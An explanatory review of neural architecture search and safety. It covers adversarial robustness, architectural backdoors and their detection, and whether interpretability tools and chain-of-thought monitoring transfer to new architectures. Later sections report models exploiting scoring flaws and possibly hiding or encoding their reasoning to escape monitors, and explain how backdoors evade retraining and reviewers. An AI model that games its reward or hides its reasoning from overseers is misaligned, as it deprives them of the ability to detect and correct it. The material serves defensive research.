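| ResNet-18, hand-designed | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| DenseNet-169, hand-designed | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| DARTS | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |
| NSGA-Net, evolutionary search | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| ProxylessNAS, gradient search | 97.9% | 51.7% | 3.2% |
| Random DARTS cells (average of four runs) | 95.6% | not reported | 14.5% |
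| Groups of small random DARTS networks | 93.8% | not reported | 21.7% |

Most of the searched networks look more robust than the hand-designed ones under FGSM, but they all look much less robust under PGD. PGD is the better test because it finds errors that FGSM's single step misses.

The gap may have little to do with search, though. Devaguptapu and colleagues used networks that other teams had released, or trained them until they reached the published accuracy, so the training recipes differed. Their ResNets reached about 94% on clean images, while a later study reached 96.6% with a ResNet and a longer training recipe. Across the table, groups with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower robustness, whether or not a search designed the network. The last row is close to ResNet-18 on both measures.

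Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search itself causes the weakness, because random cells from the same space were more robust. But those random networks averaged only 95.6% accuracy on clean images, below the worst of the 214 random DARTS architectures that Yang and colleagues trained. The random networks were therefore probably trained with a weaker recipe than the searched ones. Their robustness also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

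On larger or harder datasets, the results are less clear than the paper's conclusion that hand-designed networks are more robust there. Under PGD on ImageNet, the right label was among the network's top five answers for 4.7% of images with ResNet-50, 6.5% with ProxylessNAS and 10.5% with DenseNet-169. EfficientNet-B4, which people enlarged from a searched network, reached 17.0%, more than any of the hand-designed networks. On Flowers102, the hand-designed VGG-16 came first with 27.6%, but DARTS came second with 19.3%.

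Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) made a better-controlled comparison in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*. They trained ten architectures from NAS methods (one of them drawn at random) and seven hand-designed networks with the same 600-epoch recipe. The two groups had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, mostly between 96.5% and 97.2%. They then attacked each network to make it give a particular wrong answer. Against the searched networks, PGD succeeded more than 90% of the time when the target was the network's second choice, and more than 75% of the time when it was the least likely label. The hand-designed networks were more resistant in both cases, and also to an attack that used only queries.

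The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. The attack worked on seven of the ten searched networks for more than 300 of 1,000 test images, but on all seven hand-designed networks for fewer than ten images. Part of this gap arises because fooling seven of ten networks is easier than fooling seven of seven. The searched cells also resemble each other more than a ResNet resembles a VGG.

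Pang and colleagues found the same tendency with other attacks. When they gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, the searched networks lost about 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. It was also easier to copy a searched network by querying it, and to work out whether a given image had been in its training data. On that last test, where a score of 0.5 means guessing, the searched networks consistently scored slightly higher than the hand-designed ones, by over 0.05 on CIFAR-100.

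### Why a search might favour networks that are easy to attack

Pang and colleagues think the cause is short training during the search. A search that evaluates candidates before they finish training favours those that learn fast. Such networks tend to have a smooth loss, so a gradient remains useful over a longer distance, and their gradients vary little from one example to the next. Both properties make the networks easier to train, but they also help attackers who use gradients to optimize their attacks.

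Zhou and colleagues also found that DARTS selects for fast training, which supports the first half of this argument. Pang and colleagues found that, before training, the gradients of searched networks varied more than 100 times less than those of hand-designed ones. The searched cells were also shallow and wide, with an average depth of 2.8 operations, and most had more than one skip connection. The randomly drawn architecture often behaved differently from the searched ones, as one would expect if selection were the cause, but the comparison included only one random architecture.

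They also changed a DARTS cell by hand to test the idea. Making the cell deeper and replacing its skip connections with convolutions lowered PGD's success rate from 100% to 82% for easy targets and from 87% to 66% for hard ones. But the changed network was harder to train, less accurate, and more affected by wrong labels in the training data. Replacing a skip connection with a convolution also adds weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of skip connections. ResNet and DenseNet also have many skip connections, and DenseNet-169 was the most robust hand-designed network on CIFAR-10 in the earlier comparison.

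Researchers also disagree about whether smoothness makes networks more robust. Some robust search methods look for networks whose loss is smoother around each input, on the grounds that a small change to the input then raises the loss less. Smoothness can both help and hurt robustness, because it limits how quickly the slope of the loss can steepen but also makes the attacker's gradient more reliable. Which effect matters more depends on how steep the slope already is and how much the attacker may change the input.

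Several other explanations could account for part of the gap:

- **Size.** In four of five families that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested on ImageNet, larger networks resisted PGD better, and DARTS networks are small. But size is a poor guide between families. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million weights and kept 8.1% accuracy, while ResNet-50 has almost five times as many and kept 4.7%.
- **Training recipe.** This could explain much of the gap in the 2020 study, but not the gap between networks trained with the same recipe. Still, the 600-epoch schedule is the one DARTS used, and it may suit some of the networks better than others.
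- **Preparation of the input.** *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) points out that some procedures enlarge the attacker's change before it reaches the first layer. For example, dividing each colour value by 0.25 makes the change four times as large. In the same tests, the accuracy of evolved networks usually fell to zero or close to it, as it does for hand-designed networks.

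There is fairly good evidence that DARTS-like cells are easier to attack than common hand-designed networks on small images. The evidence is much weaker for architecture searches in general, because Pang and colleagues tested only cell-based spaces and mostly gradient searches.

### Every network in NAS-Bench-201 under attack

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, avoided the problem of mismatched training recipes by evaluating all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, which share one recipe. They tested the networks against four attacks at several strengths and all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity.

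Robustness varied widely even between networks of the same size. Among the 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, average accuracy over all attacks ranged from about 20% to 41%. The most robust mostly placed the two convolutions in sequence. A single convolution directly from the cell's input to its output seemed to make a network more sensitive, while a skip connection in the same place did no harm.

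Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal robustness either. In the Flowers102 results of Devaguptapu and colleagues, four networks had clean accuracies between 95.1% and 96.0%, but their accuracies under PGD ranged from 9.5% to 27.6%, though their training recipes may have differed. NAS-Bench-201 uses a fixed recipe, so we can use it to compare the networks that a search finds with different scores. The table gives averages over 100 runs of local search on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=1/255$, a much weaker attack than before.

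| Score during the search | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD | Square (queries only) | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% | 56.90% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% | 56.57% |
| Best network for each test | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% | 58.55% |

Jung and colleagues write that searching on FGSM accuracy improved robustness to all the attacks, but this holds only for attacks that use gradients. Accuracy under PGD rose by 7 points, with a loss of 0.8 points in clean accuracy. Accuracy under Square, which doesn't use gradients, hardly changed, and accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly for all four search methods they tried. The rankings of networks under different corruptions were mostly unrelated, so a network that is accurate on blurred images may be inaccurate on noisy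 ones.

They also tested two measures of robustness that require little computation: the size of the network's response to small input changes and the curvature of its loss. Both agreed well with accuracy under weak attacks but not under strong ones, because they describe the network only near the input where they are measured, and a strong attack moves the input further away.

### What changes after adversarial training

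The most common defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images. With a seven-step attack, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 architectures this way on three datasets, with three seeds each, using about 107,000 GPU-hours.

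Their results make robust search look much less necessary. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was only 0.322 after ordinary training, but 0.985 after adversarial training. The first figure is probably low partly because few networks keep much accuracy under such a strong attack without adversarial training, so many of the scores being ranked are near zero.

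A developer who plans to use adversarial training should choose an architecture by its clean accuracy after ordinary training and ignore the table of robustness after ordinary training, at least in this search space. Robustness after adversarial training had a correlation of 0.970 with that clean accuracy, but only 0.382 with robustness after ordinary training.

Searching on clean accuracy also gave nearly the same results as searching on robust accuracy. Local search reached 47.8% accuracy under PGD when it searched on clean accuracy and 48.1% when it searched on PGD accuracy. The most robust network in the table reached 48.2%. Searching on robust scores does find more robust networks, as Wu and colleagues say, but the gain was 0.3 points or less for all three methods.

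Robust networks lose clean accuracy mainly because of how they are trained. The most robust adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 94.7% for the best ordinarily trained one. Some of this gap may come from its shorter training, 50 epochs instead of 200. But the adversarially trained network withstood changes eight times as large as those in Jung's table. As in the comparisons of clean accuracy, the training recipe had a larger effect than the choice among good architectures. *RobustART* (2021) extends the comparison to ImageNet, with 49 hand-designed networks, 1,200 searched ones and more than ten training techniques.

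### Searching for robustness directly

*Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an early method that scores each candidate network by its accuracy on adversarial examples. Devaguptapu and colleagues point out that these examples were fixed in advance. A network can do well on a fixed set because it differs from the networks the attacker originally targeted, and still fail when someone attacks it directly. *NERO-Net* (2026) makes the same criticism of later searches that save computation by reusing old adversarial examples.

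RobNet, introduced in *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), combines a supernet with adversarial training. At each step, the program picks one candidate from the supernet, attacks it, and updates the shared weights on the altered images. Because the candidate changes, the altered images aren't all designed to fool the same architecture. After training, the program samples candidates, fine-tunes each briefly, and measures its accuracy under attack. Fine-tuning raises this accuracy considerably. The method still depends on how well shared-weight scores rank the candidates, and it doesn't show how much of the final robustness comes from the architecture.

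Other searches treat accuracy and robustness as separate goals. Suppose three networks have clean accuracies of 94%, 93% and 92%, and accuracies under attack of 20%, 30% and 28%. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so the program drops it. It keeps the other two and lets people decide whether to give up one point of accuracy for 10 points of robustness. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, lists MORAS as an evolutionary search of this kind and describes a later method that reduces total computation by combining evaluations that need little computation with ones that need a lot.

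Unlike RobNet, *NERO-Net* leaves adversarial training out of the search, so any robustness it finds should come from the structure. This makes it a cleaner way to study architecture. It evolves convolutional networks with a score that combines accuracy before and after an attack. But if the low correlation of 0.382 in NAS-Bench-201 also holds in other spaces, the networks it selects won't necessarily be the most robust after adversarial training. The method makes most sense for people who can't run adversarial training or can't accept its loss of clean accuracy.

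### Behaviour hidden in the structure

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In most known attacks, the attacker puts it into the weights, often by tampering with the training data, and retraining from scratch on trusted data removes it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can also place a backdoor in the architecture, where it can survive complete retraining. Someone who downloads only a network's code and trains it on their own data may therefore still end up with a backdoored network.

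Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, found that architectural backdoors need not affect a network's performance on normal data. In their tests, networks with and without a backdoor ended up with identical weights when trained from the same seed, so no amount of testing on normal data can tell them apart. Most versions of the backdoor increased running time by about 4 to 8%, but a buyer without a clean copy for comparison wouldn't notice.

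*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) reports a search designed to find architectures with an exploitable weakness, whereas the weakness that Pang and colleagues measured was accidental. Because someone can make a search produce a vulnerable architecture, people who rely on one have to protect its scoring program as well as the code it returns.

### How well people find such backdoors

Langford and colleagues tested 11 students and researchers from a university computer science department. They first showed participants pairs of networks and asked which they would rather use. When one network in a pair had a backdoor, participants chose it 33% of the time. They based their choices mainly on coding style, simplicity and familiarity. The 33% figure is weak evidence about whether backdoors affected their choices, because the networks in each pair had different architectures, and participants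 may have preferred ResNet to AlexNet for other reasons.

In the next part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and gave participants two minutes to examine each network. Participants found the backdoor in 37% of the 30 cases where there was one. (The paper also gives a figure of 10 out of 55, but 25 of those 55 cases had no backdoor.) The success rate varied widely by network, from four out of five reviews to one out of eight. Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. They also suspected harmless code in 40% of the reviews of clean networks. The most common false alarm was a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights.

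Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, repeated the study with 14 practitioners, three of them from industry. This time each pair was a clean and an altered version of the same model, which makes the preferences easier to interpret. Participants had 15 minutes for four files. Nobody raised a security concern. Eight of the 14 preferred the altered version of one model, and 10 preferred the altered version of the other. After a warning and five more minutes, one participant found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

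Both groups of researchers say that their samples are too small to estimate general detection rates. Even if each person had a 19% chance of noticing a problem without a warning, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 14 did. But the task was easier than real review in one respect, because participants received only the relevant files and didn't have to find them among thousands of others.

### Automated checks

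In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six altered networks to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 found none of the backdoors. Google's Bard found many of them and generally did better than the human participants, but it also flagged harmless parts and sometimes refused to answer. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones would probably do better.

Programs can also inspect the computation graph, which shows what the network computes after the software has translated the code. Langford and colleagues recommend tracing the raw input and checking that nothing alters its path to the trainable layers. They also suggest forbidding any long sequence of operations without weights unless the sequence is approved. A list of forbidden patterns wouldn't work, because the same function can be written in too many ways. Inspection also has limits, since some harmless networks look suspicious and one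 popular drawing tool leaves out every operation that has no weights.

A check can be much more reliable if it tests one exact property. Companies that run a model for many customers often process several customers' inputs in one batch, and a backdoor could let one customer read or change another's results. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) introduces a program that labels each customer's input and follows the labels through the model's computation graph. The program certifies the model if it can prove that no output depends on another customer's input. Such a proof is possible because computation graphs have much simpler control flow than ordinary software. The certificate doesn't cover leaks through timing, or backdoors that affect only the customer who sent the trigger.

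Defenders can also add trainable layers before and after the suspect network, so that a trigger reaches it in distorted form. Langford and colleagues report that this disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Defenders do not need to find the backdoor first.

Briglia and colleagues instead monitor the model while it runs. Their detector learns how much the internal values normally change from one layer to the next and raises an alarm when the pattern is unusual. It caught 92.4% of triggered inputs to one model, with false alarms on 9.9% of normal inputs, and all triggered inputs to the other, with false alarms on 2.6%. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would still be about 260 false alarms for each real one at the 2.6% rate. They tested the detector only on their own kind of backdoor, and an attacker who knew about it might be able to avoid it.

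### When agents write the model code

No published study seems to measure how well people or programs find hidden behaviour in model code written by agents. Existing results suggest that having people read all of it would not work. ASI-Arch produced 1,773 designs, which would take one reviewer 59 hours at two minutes each. At the error rates in Langford's study, that reviewer would wrongly suspect about 700 clean designs and miss most of the bad ones.

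New designs are also harder to review than familiar ones. If someone claims that a file contains a ResNet, a program can compare it with the official version and list every difference, but a new layer has no official version to compare against. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that architecture searches make backdoors harder to detect because they produce complicated structures in which extra logic is less conspicuous. Participants in both user studies distrusted unfamiliar code whether or not it was harmful, and most of the code in a new architecture is unfamiliar.

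Even if no agent is malicious, someone could tamper with the starting architecture, a library or a shared record of earlier designs, and agents might copy the altered code into many new networks. Retraining the winning network with new seeds would not remove the behaviour that code causes.

Developers can reduce the problem by limiting what agents may change. ASI-Arch's agents could rewrite only one type of layer, so that layer never received the raw text. According to Langford and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know the weights needs a point in the network where the data still has a recognizable meaning, and most networks have only a few such points. If agents can't edit the code at those points, reviewers can concentrate on the boundary between the layer and the rest of the network. The agents in AgentNAS and EvoTreeNAD write whole networks, so there is no such boundary, and automated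 checks of the complete graph matter more.

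## Whether safety methods carry over to new architectures

Inspecting a network's graph for hidden code is one way to judge whether the network is safe to use. Researchers developed many of the other methods on transformers, and a search can return a network that lacks the parts those methods rely on.

Behavioural tests depend least on a network's structure, since the other checks need something from inside it. A tester gives the model a task and judges the result, so the same test works on any architecture with the same kinds of input and output. But the tester has to rerun every test on the new model, because the old results don't carry over. If that model can repeat its layers more often for harder problems, the tester should also allow as many repeats as any user could.

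| Check | What it needs | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | the same kinds of input and output | none, but every test needs rerunning |
| Steering, lenses and probes | a vector that passes from layer to layer | removing that vector |
| Circuit analysis | known parts, such as attention heads | replacing those parts |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | long reasoning that has to pass through text | a hidden route from later layers back to earlier ones |

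### Interpretability tools on recurrent models

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal values. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools made for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that keep a memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. Like transformers, these models have a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its result, and the three tools need little else.

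The first tool steers a model's behaviour. The researchers took multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or resisting being shut down, and recorded the model's internal values for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{steer}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell\mid\text{behaviour}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell\mid\text{no behaviour}\right]$$

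where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more or less likely. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Both figures come from the best layer, so they are probably a little too high. Steering had almost no effect on some behaviours in either model. RWKV responded less strongly than the transformer Llama 2 but more consistently.

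Paulo and colleagues also made a version of the tool that adds the vector to the recurrent memory. In one example, they computed the difference between an instruction to use French and one to write in English, and added it once, just before the answer. RWKV then wrote its story in French. Steering the memory and the residual stream together worked only slightly better than steering just one, perhaps because a change to the residual stream also reaches the memory.

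The second tool, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Researchers train a small linear conversion for each layer, then apply the model's normal output step. Mamba's predictions improved with each layer, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's first layers, the lens returned the token the model had just received, because Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. A small design choice like this can change what a tool shows even when the tool works.

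The third experiment tested whether a model's internal values contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the internal values for easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

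The best simple probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On two of the 11 tasks, it did no better than guessing on Mamba, but it did about as badly on the transformer, so the new architecture didn't cause those failures. For another probe, the results summary lists 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for the transformer, but the transformer's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71, so Mamba's lead is much smaller than the 0.24 gap in the summary. A detector for unusual internal values worked slightly less well on Mamba.

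These results are encouraging for searches that replace one type of layer and leave the residual stream unchanged, as ASI-Arch and the search behind Context-First DeltaNet did. They are less relevant to searches whose grammar or agent can rewrite the whole network.

### Tracing causes through a memory

Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit analysis, which tries to find the particular parts that produce a behaviour and the connections between them. In a transformer, researchers often start with the attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to the output. The network computes these weights directly. Linear attention never does, but the formula for its memory allows researchers to reconstruct them. In the simplest version, the output is

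$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\left(k_i^\top q_t\right)v_i$$

so the token at position $i$ has the weight $k_i^\top q_t$. Under the delta rule, every later correction also changes that weight, which becomes

$$a_{t,i}=\beta_i\,k_i^\top\left(I-\beta_{i+1}k_{i+1}k_{i+1}^\top\right)\cdots\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)q_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When a text pairs the same key first with 5 and then with 3, as in the earlier example, plain linear attention gives both tokens a weight of 1. The delta rule with $\beta=1$ lowers the first token's weight to 0. To explain an output, a researcher therefore has to consider every key stored since the token in question. Searched designs add gates and convolutions to this, and the second memory in Context-First DeltaNet gives each token another route to the output.

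*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applied circuit analysis to Mamba on a standard task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still concludes that many techniques and findings do not apply directly to models like Mamba. It raises questions such as how a recurrent memory stores and updates information, and how to trace a cause from one update to the next.

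The review describes a different problem in mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many small networks. A common technique, activation patching, copies an internal value from one run into another and measures how the output changes. In a mixture of experts, the copied value can also change which experts the later layers use. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 60%, the researcher can't tell how much of the rise comes directly from the copied value and how much from the change of experts. Forcing the later layers to keep their original experts would separate the two effects, but it might also put the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

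These concerns also apply to current systems. Liquid AI's LFM2, for example, uses attention in 6 of its 16 layers, so a tool that examines only attention heads leaves out most of the network.

### Why written reasoning is informative

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitoring program can search this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models exploit a flaw in their scoring, the text often contains explicit signs of this, such as the phrase "Let's hack".

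This works partly because of how transformers are built. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the text, because each token the last layer produces becomes an input to the first. A calculation with more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore go through written tokens. If each layer performs one step, a model with 80 layers must write at least 12 tokens during a 1,000-step calculation.

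Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write its reasoning down from a tendency to do so. Both help a monitor, but training can remove the tendency more easily. Even when a model needs to write its reasoning down, that reasoning may be hard to monitor, because the model could give words private meanings or write down only the harmless part. Some harmful actions need so few steps that the model can plan them without writing anything.

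A model's written reasoning can become less readable even if its architecture stays the same. Training that rewards only the final answer may let the text drift away from ordinary language, and training that rewards the text for looking acceptable may teach the model to leave things out. Larger models can also carry out more reasoning steps without writing them down. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledged this and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to.

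The main argument still seems to hold for linear attention and Mamba. Each layer's memory carries information from one token to the next, but information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through the text. The memory updates are also simple enough to combine in parallel during training, and that simplicity limits how much step-by-step reasoning a single layer can do.

Other architectures do let a model reason without writing out its steps, and Korbak and colleagues cite two examples. In a 2024 design by Hao and colleagues, the network's last hidden vector becomes its next input, so the model can reason for several steps without producing a token. In a 2025 design by Geiping and colleagues, the network runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. A hidden vector can also hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000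 holds at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits. A monitor can't read such vectors as text, even if training never encouraged the model to hide anything.

### Whether a search could preserve readable reasoning

A search that scores designs only on accuracy and speed does not protect readable reasoning, and may select against it. Every written token requires another pass through the network, so a design that does the same work in hidden vectors can be faster. It can also be more accurate. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, solves puzzles without writing any reasoning, and its outer loop raised its score considerably. A search that could add such a loop would probably have kept it.

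One remedy is to include readability in the score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two metrics that need little computation. Legibility measures whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can grade both.

But using these grades in a search raises two problems. First, the small networks that searches train, often with 20 to 150 million weights, write almost no reasoning that a grader could assess. Second, selecting for a grade favours designs that exploit the grader, as with any other score. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training may put similar pressure on written reasoning over many training runs, even if no single run rewards that reasoning. A search with hundreds of candidates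 would apply this pressure much faster.

It seems safer to restrict the architecture itself. The causality test for leaks from later tokens has a natural counterpart here. Let $h^{(\ell)}_s$ be the output of layer $\ell$ at position $s$. With the written tokens held fixed, a rule could require

$$\frac{\partial h^{(\ell)}_s}{\partial h^{(m)}_t}=0\quad\text{for all } s>t\text{ and }\ell\le m$$

Under this rule, a change to a layer's output at one token must not affect that layer or any earlier one at later tokens. Transformers and simple linear attention satisfy the rule, but a network that feeds its last vector back to its first layer does not. The rule would still allow a block that repeats many times before each token, so the search would also need to limit the number of successive steps per token. Unlike a readability grade, both rules work on an untrained network of any size.

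Such rules preserve a model's ability to reason through text, but they can't guarantee that the text is understandable or accurately reflects the model's reasoning. For finalists large enough to reason in writing, developers could change part of the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, which is another test that Korbak and colleagues describe. If the answer rarely changes, the text probably had little effect on it.

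*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate hidden reasoning into text. That would allow more freedom in choosing an architecture, but someone would have to show that the translations are accurate.

### How much architecture research speeds up AI

Developers will have to repeat these checks more often if AI systems speed up the research that produces new architectures. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and contributes to more than 90% of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's research. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Infobae's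 *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), although researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

People still supplied most of the central ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher said an idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

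In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times also plausible (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and sees no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions properly.

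Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI's share is below half. The argument uses a model in which progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{computation for experiments})^{0.45}$$

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, whereas doubling both labour and computation doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation. Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate of AI's contribution includes the effects of both the higher productivity and the added computation.

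None of these figures isolates the effect of architecture. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of this research. But "algorithms" covers far more than a network's structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A better architecture would normally lower the pretraining loss, so most of this gain probably came from the reinforcement learning that followed. Architecture can still help indirectly, for instance by making the model faster during reinforcement learning.

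Studies of earlier progress also attribute a modest share of it to architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of text datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the recipes account for about a third of the total gain, and that third includes optimizers and other training settings as well as architecture.

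*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured individual changes and found small gains from activation functions and from how models encode word order. Gains from normalization and the optimizer were larger but still below a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7 over an older recurrent network, but the changes together gave only 7.9. When a search finds many small improvements, their combined gain may therefore be smaller than the separate gains suggest.

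These experiments used small models, so they may understate how much architecture matters. Patel and Han themselves argue that better models helped mainly by making training possible at sizes where older designs became unstable or ran out of memory. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixtures of experts save 10% in a small training run and a factor of four in one 100,000 times larger. A search among small networks could easily miss such a design, because variation between random seeds can hide a small gain.

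Automated research therefore needs large test runs, and agents can't reduce the computation those runs take by proposing ideas faster. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. It could slow searches like the one behind Context-First DeltaNet more, because one run at the larger size takes as much computation as testing dozens of candidates.

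### What safety frameworks require when the structure changes

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly base their rules on what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers name certain capabilities in advance, test for them, and use the results to decide whether to continue developing or releasing the model. Under such rules, a new architecture matters only through the capabilities it produces.

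Suppose a company replaces a transformer with an equally capable network that reasons in hidden vectors. The company can no longer monitor the model's reasoning, but a rule based on capabilities requires nothing new because every capability test gives the same result. The company would notice the loss if it had to present a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* states that such an argument needs models whose reasoning people can monitor, and tests of what those models can do without writing their reasoning down.

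Some newer proposals come closer to covering changes in network structure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But the company in the example would still cross no limit if its new network had the same loss as the old one. Kaplan, who wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, thinks a limit on loss alone is inadequate and would also test directly whether models can evade monitoring.

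When a review happens also matters, because a search trains many designs before anyone considers releasing one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that US law require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). For a search with thousands of small runs, it would make more sense to assess the search space and its limits once, then assess each finalist before training it at full size.

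The most specific advice comes from Korbak and colleagues, several of whom work at the leading companies. They recommend that a developer considering an architecture without readable reasoning weigh that loss before going ahead, and explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The advice is voluntary, and the part about explaining the decision applies only to released models.
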